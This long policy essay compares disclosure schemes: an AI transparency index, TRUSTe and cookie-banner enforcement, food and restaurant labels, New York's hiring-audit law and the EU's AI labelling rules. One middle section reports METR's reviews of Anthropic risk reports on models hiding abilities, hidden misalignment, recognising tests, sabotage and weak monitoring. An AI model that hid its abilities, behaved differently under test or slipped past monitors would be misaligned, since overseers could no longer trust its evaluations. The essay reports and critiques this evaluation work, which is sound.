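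The index awards points for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows. A company earns the same point for publishing a large carbon footprint as for publishing a small one. A high score therefore does not mean that a model is safe or that the company treats its data workers well.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
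| October 2023 | 10 | Public material the researchers found | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports the companies wrote for the index | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; public material for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new way of collecting information, which let companies use their reports to publish facts they had never released. On average, they did so for 16.6 indicators. Three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, earned about half their points this way. Some of the new information was easy to give, such as a statement that the company used no human labour to create its training data, but several companies also set up internal processes to prepare their reports. Outside scoring can evidently get companies to disclose more, at least for a year.

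In 2025 the average fell almost back to its starting level. Meta lost 29 points, half its score, while Mistral lost 37 and OpenAI 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each. IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies disclosed the least about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the models' effects on the economy. They have practical reasons to keep the first two secret, since details of training data can help copyright holders sue and details of computing power can help competitors.

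Most companies publish test results for their models' abilities and risks, but outsiders can do little with them. Companies often leave out the methods, or the code and prompts needed to repeat a test, and only some let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory, so readers cannot tell how much ability a published score reflects. Milgrom's model of the salesman predicts this kind of omission.

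The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which supports another part of the theory. Business customers have lawyers and procurement staff who can ask for documents and notice when one is missing, so more of them may be attentive in the economists' sense. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

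### How far the scores are comparable

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies cut back, because the researchers changed the indicators as well as the list of companies. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but for 2025 the team rewrote many of them to keep up with the technology. It merged separate groups on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one, and added a group of seven indicators on monitoring after release, such as whether the company reports security incidents. Only one of the seven indicators now covering a model's impact comes from the earlier editions.

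Rewriting the questions can lower a company's score even if it publishes exactly what it did before. Suppose a company earned two points for describing its model's risks in two ways. If the researchers merge those two questions and add one about training data, the company loses a point unless it also discloses information about that data.

The arrival of new companies also lowered the average. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each in 2025, and Alibaba and DeepSeek scored about 30 each. The 2024 edition included none of these four. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49 instead of about 41, so newcomers account for nearly half of the fall. Five companies from 2024 also dropped out.

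Scores also fell because some companies stopped cooperating with the index. Wan and colleagues had to collect the information on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI themselves, and found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The score therefore partly measures how much work a company will do for the researchers.

Some companies nevertheless became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its 2025 total was far above its 2023 score. Companies' rankings are safer to compare across years than their totals, because every company faced the same questions in a given year. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. To measure the change in totals,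 the researchers would have to score the 2024 documents against the 2025 questions.

### Cards that come late or not at all

A document published weeks after a model's release cannot help people who adopt it in the first days. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labeled it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August.

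In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models, but the promise applied only to models more powerful than those already available. Each company could decide whether a release was significant enough, or whether an "experimental" version counted as a release. The AdChoices rules had a similar weakness, since each member could decide what its opt-out covered.

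Three cases cannot show how often companies publish late, and the transparency index only partly measures the problem. Two of its 2025 indicators require a company to publish its ability and risk tests when it releases the model, so a late card should lower the company's score. But the index scores flagship models, so a company can release a lesser model with no card and keep the same score.

### What happened when outsiders tested a risk report

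Risk reports are harder to audit with a checklist because the reader has to judge whether the developer's tests, surveys and safeguards are strong enough to support its argument. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several such arguments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are poor at judging such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, an error that a study of completeness would not catch.

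METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research. If it had relied only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed. A report can therefore reach an accurate conclusion from inadequate evidence, and a reader who sees only the report cannot tell when that has happened.

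Anthropic's next report, its *Risk Report* of August 2026, was long and detailed, and would do well on completeness. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. They include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases Anthropic considered. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in its case, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

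In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

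That last doubt is the most serious, because passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the test also passes most dangerous models. If one model in ten is dangerous, and a developer's tests pass 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 6.6%. If the tests passed only 5% of dangerous models, a pass would lower it to about 0.6%. A risk report could describe both results in the same words. An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities also weakens as models become more capable, so METR's agreement about the models of summer 2026 does not extend to later ones.

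Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed an internal version of the report. It contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view. The review was also fairly light, because the team had no access to the company beyond the report. It could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but could not check the evidence against Anthropic's records.

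A second pair of reviews in November went further, as Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

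The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would also have been true if the speed-up were 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference affected the risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

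Other readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a silent omission because readers know that something is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

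How far readers can trust METR's review depends partly on the terms METR worked under. Anthropic could veto or redact the October review, though it did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology but changed none of its conclusions. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. METR had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The agreement was unpaid, so METR did not depend on Anthropic's fees as TRUSTe depended on its clients'. But it did depend on Anthropic for access, which a developer can refuse to a critic. METR's harsh published findings suggest that this dependence had not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic.

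The reviews have had some effect on the documents. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. In May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report on automated research. Such corrections help later readers. It is harder to tell whether a review has ever led a customer to choose another model or a developer to delay one, because companies rarely make those decisions public.

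## What changed when disclosure was enforced or made compulsory

Outside reviewers such as METR can criticise a disclosure but, unlike governments, they cannot punish the company behind it. Governments have fined certifiers and websites over privacy disclosures and made some labels compulsory. Comparing companies' conduct before and after can show what these fines and requirements achieved. The cause of any difference is rarely clear, because a new law can change three things at once: whether a company must disclose, what the disclosure looks like, and whether anyone checks it. The most useful cases are those where only one of the three changed.

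### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified its clients every year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. The agency also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. Chris Babel, TRUSTe's chief executive, told the Associated Press (2014) that the missed reviews involved clients with multi-year contracts, and that TRUSTe had reviewed "the vast majority" of them every other year.

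TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The terms probably mattered more than the money. The FTC (2015) approved a final order that barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certified websites and required it to report in detail each year on its children's programme. Each breach of such an order could cost up to $16,000, so another 1,000 missed reviews might have cost up to 80 times the settlement.

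According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the order specified no consequences for companies that held TRUSTe's certifications, so a site lost nothing under it if TRUSTe had skipped its review.

In 2017 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, fined TRUSTe another $100,000 over its children's seal. According to his announcement, which the Madison County Courier printed as *Failures Left Visitors To Popular Children’s Websites Vulnerable To Illegal Tracking Technology*, TRUSTe had often left most or all of a client's children's pages out of its scans. When it found trackers, it accepted the client's word that they were legal. Babel said the investigation covered the period before the FTC's order became final in March 2015, so these failures were not a relapse after the order.

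The children's seal also protected its holders, because federal law shields websites from some enforcement if they follow an approved certifier's rules. Schneiderman's office had accused four companies of letting outsiders track children. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*, Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid a total of $835,000, but Hasbro, a TRUSTe client, paid nothing. A company can therefore benefit from buying a seal even if no parent looks at it.

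The two cases show that a certifier's checks were weak and that regulators could impose stricter ones. They don't show that certified websites treated personal data better afterwards, because nobody repeated Edelman's comparison of certified and uncertified sites.

### French fines over the missing refuse button

France is a better test, because the duty stayed much the same while enforcement changed. In October 2020 the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, published guidelines under which refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them. It gave websites until 31 March 2021 to comply, then checked 125 organisations online and ordered 94 to change their practices. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites let people accept cookies in one click but made refusing them harder. Both companies had three months to fix this or pay €100,000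 per day of delay, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, examined whether websites let visitors refuse cookies before and after the fines. They replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries, covering September 2018 to September 2024, and used software to look for a refuse option. Among the 2,479 sites that showed a banner throughout, the number offering both accept and refuse options rose from 73 (2.9%) to 760 (30.7%).

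In France, the number of sites with a refuse option did not jump after the guidelines or after the deadline. It jumped after the fines, with 16% more sites offering one in March 2022 and another 22% by September. Google had announced in April that it would redesign its banner. Most website owners seem to have waited until the regulator fined a well-known company.

The French figures come from only 81 websites, so the two jumps represent at most about 13 and 18 sites. The archives also did not contain nearly half of the banners that the researchers found by hand, though the gaps were spread across software suppliers and probably did not distort the trend. One of the researchers, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL.

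Refuse buttons also spread in countries where the CNIL has no authority, which is a bigger problem for the causal claim. Slovakia followed the same pattern as France, although Dimova and colleagues found no Slovak cookie cases or guidelines. By 2024, 43% of Slovak sites had a refuse option, slightly more than in France. The French fines may have influenced Slovak website owners, particularly after Google changed its banner across the EU, or something else may have caused the increase in both countries.

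A comparison of 23 countries is inconclusive. The share of sites with a refuse option rose with the number of cookie cases the regulator had handled (a correlation of 0.42) and more strongly with whether it had published guidance (0.62). In France, however, guidance alone had no visible effect. The correlation with guidance may exist because countries that publish it care more about privacy. Denmark had the highest share, 61%, but no recorded fines.

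Complaints also put pressure on websites. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, sent complaints to 500 websites that used OneTrust's consent software. By August, 42% had fixed the problems. noyb says the campaign also led software suppliers to change their default settings, which altered banners on sites it had never complained about. Dimova and colleagues doubt that suppliers had much influence, because refuse buttons spread at a similar pace on banners that websites built themselves. In 2024 only 49% of OneTrust banners and 55% of those from its rival Cookiebot had a refuse button.

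At least one supplier, whose logs Jha and colleagues studied, introduced a one-click refusal button eight months after the fines. In December 2022 it added an "X" that closed the banner and counted as a refusal, and more than 70% of users then refused. The logs record what people did with the buttons, which the archive study does not. Enforcement can therefore change users' choices by changing the buttons they are shown.

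CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) also examined conduct, following France's 1,000 most visited websites between early 2021 and August 2022. The share that set more than six third-party cookies before the visitor clicked anything fell from 24% to 12%, and the share that set none rose from 20% to 29%. The regulator was evaluating its own work without a comparison country, and part of the fall may reflect changes in the advertising business. But the study measured tracking itself, which a company cannot reduce by redesigning a banner.

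The improvement needed continued enforcement. CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* reports a €750,000 fine on the publisher of vanityfair.fr, where clicking "Refuse all" did not stop new cookies. The CNIL had ordered the same publisher to comply in 2021 and closed that case in 2022. In September 2025 it fined Google again, for €325 million, and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million. The crawls found tracking after a refusal on most sites with a reject button, which suggests that vanityfair.fr was not unusual.

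### From the icon to the browser signal

An opt-out signal avoids most of the steps at which AdChoices loses people, because the browser sends it automatically. Users don't have to notice a triangular icon, guess what it means or fill in a form.

Do Not Track failed as a voluntary signal. Browsers let people send it from 2011, but no law required websites to obey it. The Digital Advertising Alliance said in 2012 that it would honour such a signal, then walked out of the talks on a common standard in 2013. The World Wide Web Consortium closed its working group in January 2019, after few websites had adopted the standard.

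Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. The difference is that California law treats the signal as a valid request to stop selling or sharing a person's data. In August 2022 the state's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which had ignored the signal. The retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in September 2025 in a case that also involved ignored signals.

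This comes closest to testing the effect of compulsion alone, because the technology hardly changed. It supports the claim that a signal without legal force achieves little. It is harder to say how much legal force achieves, because a list of fines doesn't show what share of websites obey.

Fines became frequent in late 2026. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, reached a $910,986 settlement with Polaris, a maker of off-road vehicles. Polaris had ignored browser signals, and its "Decline All" button triggered a Meta pixel, code that reports visits to Meta (De La Torre, 2026, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*). The joint investigation also led to Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law. The agency could not have known that the button did not work as labeled without opening the page and watching its traffic.

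Other recent cases concern companies that did not let people refuse. In October Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million because its app offered no way to opt out of data sales, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports that FedEx will pay nearly $3 million for sharing visitors' data with advertisers without telling them or letting them refuse. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) announced a further penalty on 17 November. These sums are small for such companies. Google's French fine was also small, at less than 0.1% of its parent company's 2021 revenue, yet Google changed its banner across the EU. The order to change and the threat of further penalties may matter more than the initial fine.

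People still have to turn the signal on, and until now many have had to install another browser or an extension to do so. A California law signed in October 2025 requires every browser to include the setting from 1 January 2027 and to make it easy to find. The law doesn't require browsers to switch it on by default. Few people change the default on a cookie banner, so uptake may stay low even when the setting is easy to find.

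In 2025 the NAI retired its opt-out tools, whose reliance on cookies Leibowitz had criticised in 2009. The blue triangle remains on ads, but people in states that recognise the opt-out signal can now refuse without clicking the icon.

### Europe's dispute over Article 88b

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a browser signal that could communicate consent for a particular website or purpose as well as refusal. Global Privacy Control can communicate only refusal. Article 88b, part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, would have required websites and apps to accept and respect a choice sent automatically by a browser. The rule would have applied to websites after two years and to the makers of all but the smallest browsers after four, with an exemption for media companies.

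The Council deleted the article from its draft in June 2026. Privacy and consumer groups had defended it as a rare part of the package that helped ordinary people. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, told governments that the article would deliver "actual simplification for consumers". In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that 19 organisations had asked for the article's return in an open letter. They included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had helped to found TRUSTe.

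The main argument against a browser-level choice is economic. A study by Implement Consulting Group, produced for Google according to PPC Land, estimated that it would cut consent rates by 60 to 65% and cost European businesses €40 to 50 billion a year in revenue from advertising. The study based its model on Apple's tracking prompt. noyb replied that Google was assuming a single switch for all advertising, whereas the Commission's text would let people consent to a newspaper but not to Google. Industry groups also argue that a setting chosen in advance cannot amount to informed consent for a specific purpose, so websites would have to keep asking.

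noyb says that only 3 to 10% of people want companies to track them, which is probably too low. 61% of Farronato and colleagues' American participants accepted everything on a neutral banner, and 59% of respondents to a 2022 CNIL poll in France said they accepted cookies, though some of them may only have wanted the banner gone.

Google's figure attributes the loss to the browser signal, but fair banners would cause part of it. In the logs that Jha and colleagues studied, acceptance fell from about 90% to under 40% once refusing took a single click. The Council's position requires one-click refusal, so much of the predicted fall in consent could happen with or without Article 88b, at least on websites that still hide the refuse button. The estimate also leaves out the time people would save.

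Governments found the economic case persuasive. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that France and Germany warned of harm to European business. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 without the signal. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the cases that would no longer need a banner, such as a website counting its own visitors anonymously. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but not because it omitted the signal. Germany thought even the four-month wait before a site could ask again was too long and wanted three months.

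The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it could restore the article before negotiating with the Council. If the Council's version is adopted, member states will have two years after it takes effect to write the cookie rules into national law.

### Food labels and restaurant grades

Privacy rules rarely vary in a way that separates compulsion from checking. Labels on food, restaurants and hiring software vary more.

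| Scheme | Must the company display it? | Who decides what it shows? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Choices, United States, 2009 | No | A programme backed by food companies | The programme's administrators |
| Warning labels, Chile, 2016 | Yes, above set limits | The government | The government |
| Restaurant grades, Los Angeles County, 1998 | Yes in some cities, optional in others | The county | County inspectors, at every restaurant |
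| Hiring algorithm audits, New York City, 2023 | Yes | The city, but employers judge whether it applies to them | Auditors the employer hires; the city responds to complaints |

Smart Choices was a green tick that American food companies could print on the front of products that met the programme's nutrition criteria. It reached shops in August 2009. In September the New York Times reported that Froot Loops, a breakfast cereal about 41% sugar by weight, had qualified. The criteria allowed cereals up to 12 grams of sugar per serving, exactly the amount in Froot Loops. In October the Food and Drug Administration said it would look into misleading labels on the front of packages, Connecticut's attorney general opened an investigation, and the programme's organisers suspended it.

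The tick's standard was set low enough for the companies' own products to pass, as with TRUSTe's single badge. The tick was accurate by that standard, so better auditing would not have fixed the problem. The episode shows that official attention can end a voluntary scheme within weeks, but this one ended too soon for anyone to learn how the tick affected people's diets.

Since June 2016, Chile has required packaged foods high in sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat to carry black octagonal labels stating what they are high in. A company that doesn't want the label can change the recipe. Marcela Reyes and colleagues (2020) compared products on sale before and after the law took effect and found that the share exceeding at least one of the law's limits fell from 51% to 44%.

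That comparison alone is weak, because companies might have been cutting sugar anyway and the same law restricted advertising to children and sales in schools. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (2023), by Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero, offers stronger evidence. It found that breakfast cereal recipes clustered just below the limits. A company cutting sugar to suit changing tastes would have no reason to stop just short of 22.5 grams per 100 grams, the first limit for solid food, so the clustering is good evidence that the labels caused the change. Shoppers also moved away from labelled cereals, mostly those they had wrongly believed to be healthy.

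Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County allow a direct comparison of compulsory and optional display. From January 1998, county inspectors gave each restaurant a card showing its hygiene grade: A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, B for the 80s and C for the 70s. Each city in the county decided whether restaurants had to put the card in the window, and cities acted at different times. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie used these differences in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) to separate the effect of the cards from the general trend.

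Hygiene scores rose after the cards appeared, and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Scores also rose where display was optional, though by somewhat less. The unravelling argument predicts this when its conditions hold, as they did here. The county had graded every restaurant, owners could not invent a grade, and diners could guess why a restaurant showed no card. Independent inspection seems to have achieved much of what would otherwise have required compulsory display. Still, restaurants in the optional cities may have expected display to become compulsory, and they competed with nearby restaurants that displayed their grades.

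Some of the rise in scores may have come from inspectors, who had more reason to overlook a small fault once a score of 89 meant losing the A. Illness would be a better measure, but Jin and Leslie's estimate that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne disease by 20% has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. The evidence that the cards changed restaurants' scores is therefore much better than the evidence that they reduced illness.

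### A legal duty that few employers visibly met

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a legal duty can achieve little when companies decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or employees for promotion have had to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's rules cover only software that largely replaces human judgement, for instance because its score outweighs every other criterion.

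For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers did not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law, doesn't use the software, or has decided that its software falls outside the definition. They called this "null compliance".

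Almost every ratio in the published audits was above 0.8, the figure below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so if an employer's software picks 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8. The high ratios may be because the software is fair, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law had never covered it, and publish nothing.

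In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors rang the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, staff sent three quarters of the test calls to the wrong place. The department had found one breach among the 32 companies it examined, while the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

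Wright and colleagues' count cannot show that the law had no effect, because nobody counted audits before it began and few employers would have published any. The auditors' comparison is better evidence on enforcement, because both teams looked at the same companies and differed only in how thoroughly they checked. Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law in particular, because applicants learn about the software from the notice. Those whose employer never posted one are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

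## New rules on AI labels and model documentation, and their gaps

New York City's law on hiring software achieved little partly because employers could decide that it did not cover them. The same question of who must disclose runs through the new laws on AI labels, which are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects. China made AI labels compulsory in September 2025, and laws in the EU and California took effect in August 2026. For now, the best check is to compare the legal texts with what went wrong in the older schemes. Eight tests follow from that evidence:

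1. A standard sign with words. The AdChoices triangle meant little to people without words beside it.
2. Placement on the content itself. Few people open a menu or scroll down to find a notice.
3. A duty on whoever can detect AI content. The person posting often loses attention by disclosing, whereas a platform's software can look for marks.
4. Marks that survive reposting. AdChoices opt-outs vanished with the cookies that stored them, and platforms delete most metadata.
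5. Automatic disclosure in place of case-by-case disclosure. A browser signal reaches every site without further effort from the user.
6. Access for outside auditors. University crawls exposed failures that the industry's own reports left out.
7. Penalties in use. French websites added refuse buttons after the regulator fined Google and Facebook, not after it published guidelines.
8. A consequence for silence. Without one, those with most to hide do best by disclosing nothing.

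The table applies these tests to the three labelling regimes as of early December 2026. The EU column combines the AI Act, its accompanying voluntary code, and the Digital Services Act, which governs platforms.

| Test | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sign with words | Partly: the code requires the letters "AI" and only encourages words | No: companies design their own notices | Yes: a national standard sets the wording and minimum size |
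| Placement on the content | Yes, for professionals who follow the code | Partly: AI tools must offer a visible mark, which users can decline | Yes, or beside it when a platform adds the label |
| Duty on whoever can detect AI content | Partly: AI companies must, but platforms have no direct duty to label | Yes, for large platforms from January 2027 | Yes |
| Marks that survive reposting | Partly: files carry two kinds of mark, but platforms may delete metadata | Partly: platforms may not knowingly delete it from January 2027 | Partly: platforms add metadata, but watermarks are optional |
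| Automatic disclosure | Hidden marks only | Hidden marks now, platform notices from January 2027 | Mostly |
| Access for outside auditors | Partly: free detection tools and some platform data | Partly: free detection tools | No |
| Penalties in use | No known fine under the AI Act's labelling rules | No known case | Yes, through the regulator's campaigns |
| Consequence for silence | Weak | Partly, from January 2027 | Yes: platforms can label a post "suspected" AI |

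### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the images, video, sound and text that their systems generate. They must also design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

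These duties began on 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Deepfakes made before August need no label. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower figure is the limit.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the rules mean. A deployer has to consider everyone likely to see the content, so a video that would fool only children or older people can still count as a deepfake. An AI image also counts if it makes a product look better than it is. Colour correction usually does not, and neither does a real car photographed against an AI background. Obvious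 art, satire and fiction need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

The largest exemption covers personal use. A person who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it, unless the activity regularly brings in money.

If a hobbyist posts a realistic AI video of a flood that never happened, nobody has to tell viewers it is AI-generated, although the company whose tool made it had to mark the file. If the poster makes a living from such videos, they must add a label, but to enforce this, a regulator has to identify the person behind the account, who may live outside the EU. The platform has no duty under the AI Act, because a company that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer under the guidelines. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. The video can therefore reach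 millions of people without a label even if everyone complies with Article 50.

Article 50 also applies to AI systems but not, by itself, to the models inside them. The supplier of an app built on another company's model must add a mark. The guidelines only encourage the model's developer to build one in. Regulators therefore have to pursue many small suppliers instead of a few model developers.

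### The voluntary code and its icons

Article 50 requires marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" and labels that are clear, but it does not describe either. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, gives the details. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers, civil society groups and governments. The Commission later judged it adequate, but signing it is voluntary.

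Providers that sign the code agree to mark most images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Together, these marks should survive ordinary handling such as compression, cropping, screenshots and filming a screen. Text longer than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, also needs a watermark, though the code allows for the possibility that it may be less reliable.

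Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. By 2 February 2027 they must make these tools work together, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use. This could fix one problem found in the upload tests, where platforms recognised the marks of some AI companies but missed those of others. However, platforms still don't have to run the detectors.

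The rules for visible labels are much stricter than the AdChoices rules, which accepted a link at the bottom of a page. Viewers must be able to see the label when they first see the content, without clicking anything. The label should be on the content or appear to be, in a spot such as the top right corner where no other element covers it. In a video, it must appear at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible, because people join late or share clips. Text needs a label near the top, and audio needs a spoken notice. A label that appears only in a post's description, as some do on Instagram and YouTube, would not meet these rules.

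The sign itself is weaker, because signatories must display only the capital letters "AI", in a style they choose. They can use the EU's free icons or design an equivalent, and CADE notes that using an icon does not by itself prove compliance. Adding "generated" or "modified" is optional, even though the EU's own tests found that people noticed and understood icons better with a clear text label. Without those words, a retouched photograph and an invented scene can carry the same label.

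PPC Land (2026) reports a possible reason from the law firm Bird & Bird, that calling a work "generated" could suggest it has no human author, which might weaken its copyright protection. If that was the reason, the code made labels somewhat less clear to viewers to protect the commercial interests of people who publish AI content.

### What signing gains, and who signed

Signing the code makes it easier to deal with regulators. They check whether a signatory follows the code, can treat its commitments as a reason to reduce a fine, and accept the code as a way to show compliance throughout the EU. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own measures are good enough. They may have to compare those measures with the code's and may receive more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).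 The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks this is a strong incentive for multinational companies to sign, because they would otherwise have to satisfy each country's authority separately.

Unlike members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, companies that sign the EU code must still obey a law, and authorities can demand their documents. Signing does not guarantee that a company complies. A company can also withdraw, but it then loses the benefits of signing.

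The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations that had signed by 18 November 2026. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which make many of the most widely used AI tools. Midjourney, Stability AI, xAI and Kuaishou had not signed. Kuaishou makes Kling AI, and in the September test the platforms failed to label most of the marked files from that tool. All four companies must still mark their output, but they have to justify their own methods.

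The deployer list is mostly consultancies, advertising agencies and news sites, with a few large companies such as Lufthansa. Neither the September list nor the November one includes a large social media platform. Google and Meta, which own YouTube and Instagram, signed only as providers. The deployer section covers content a company makes with AI itself, not content it hosts, so their absence doesn't mean they refused to label posts. Still, the code's placement rules bind none of the companies that decide what a label on a social media post looks like.

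The deployers who signed are also unlikely to be the main source of deceptive videos. An airline or a bank that seldom makes deepfakes gives up little by publicly accepting a labelling duty. An account whose income depends on viewers believing that its videos are real would lose far more, and it gains nothing from a good relationship with regulators.

### Why platforms answer to a different law

Platforms fall mainly under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services pose, for example to elections or public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes, and an easy way for users to add them, as one possible step. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that labelling is a clear expectation but not a direct legal duty.

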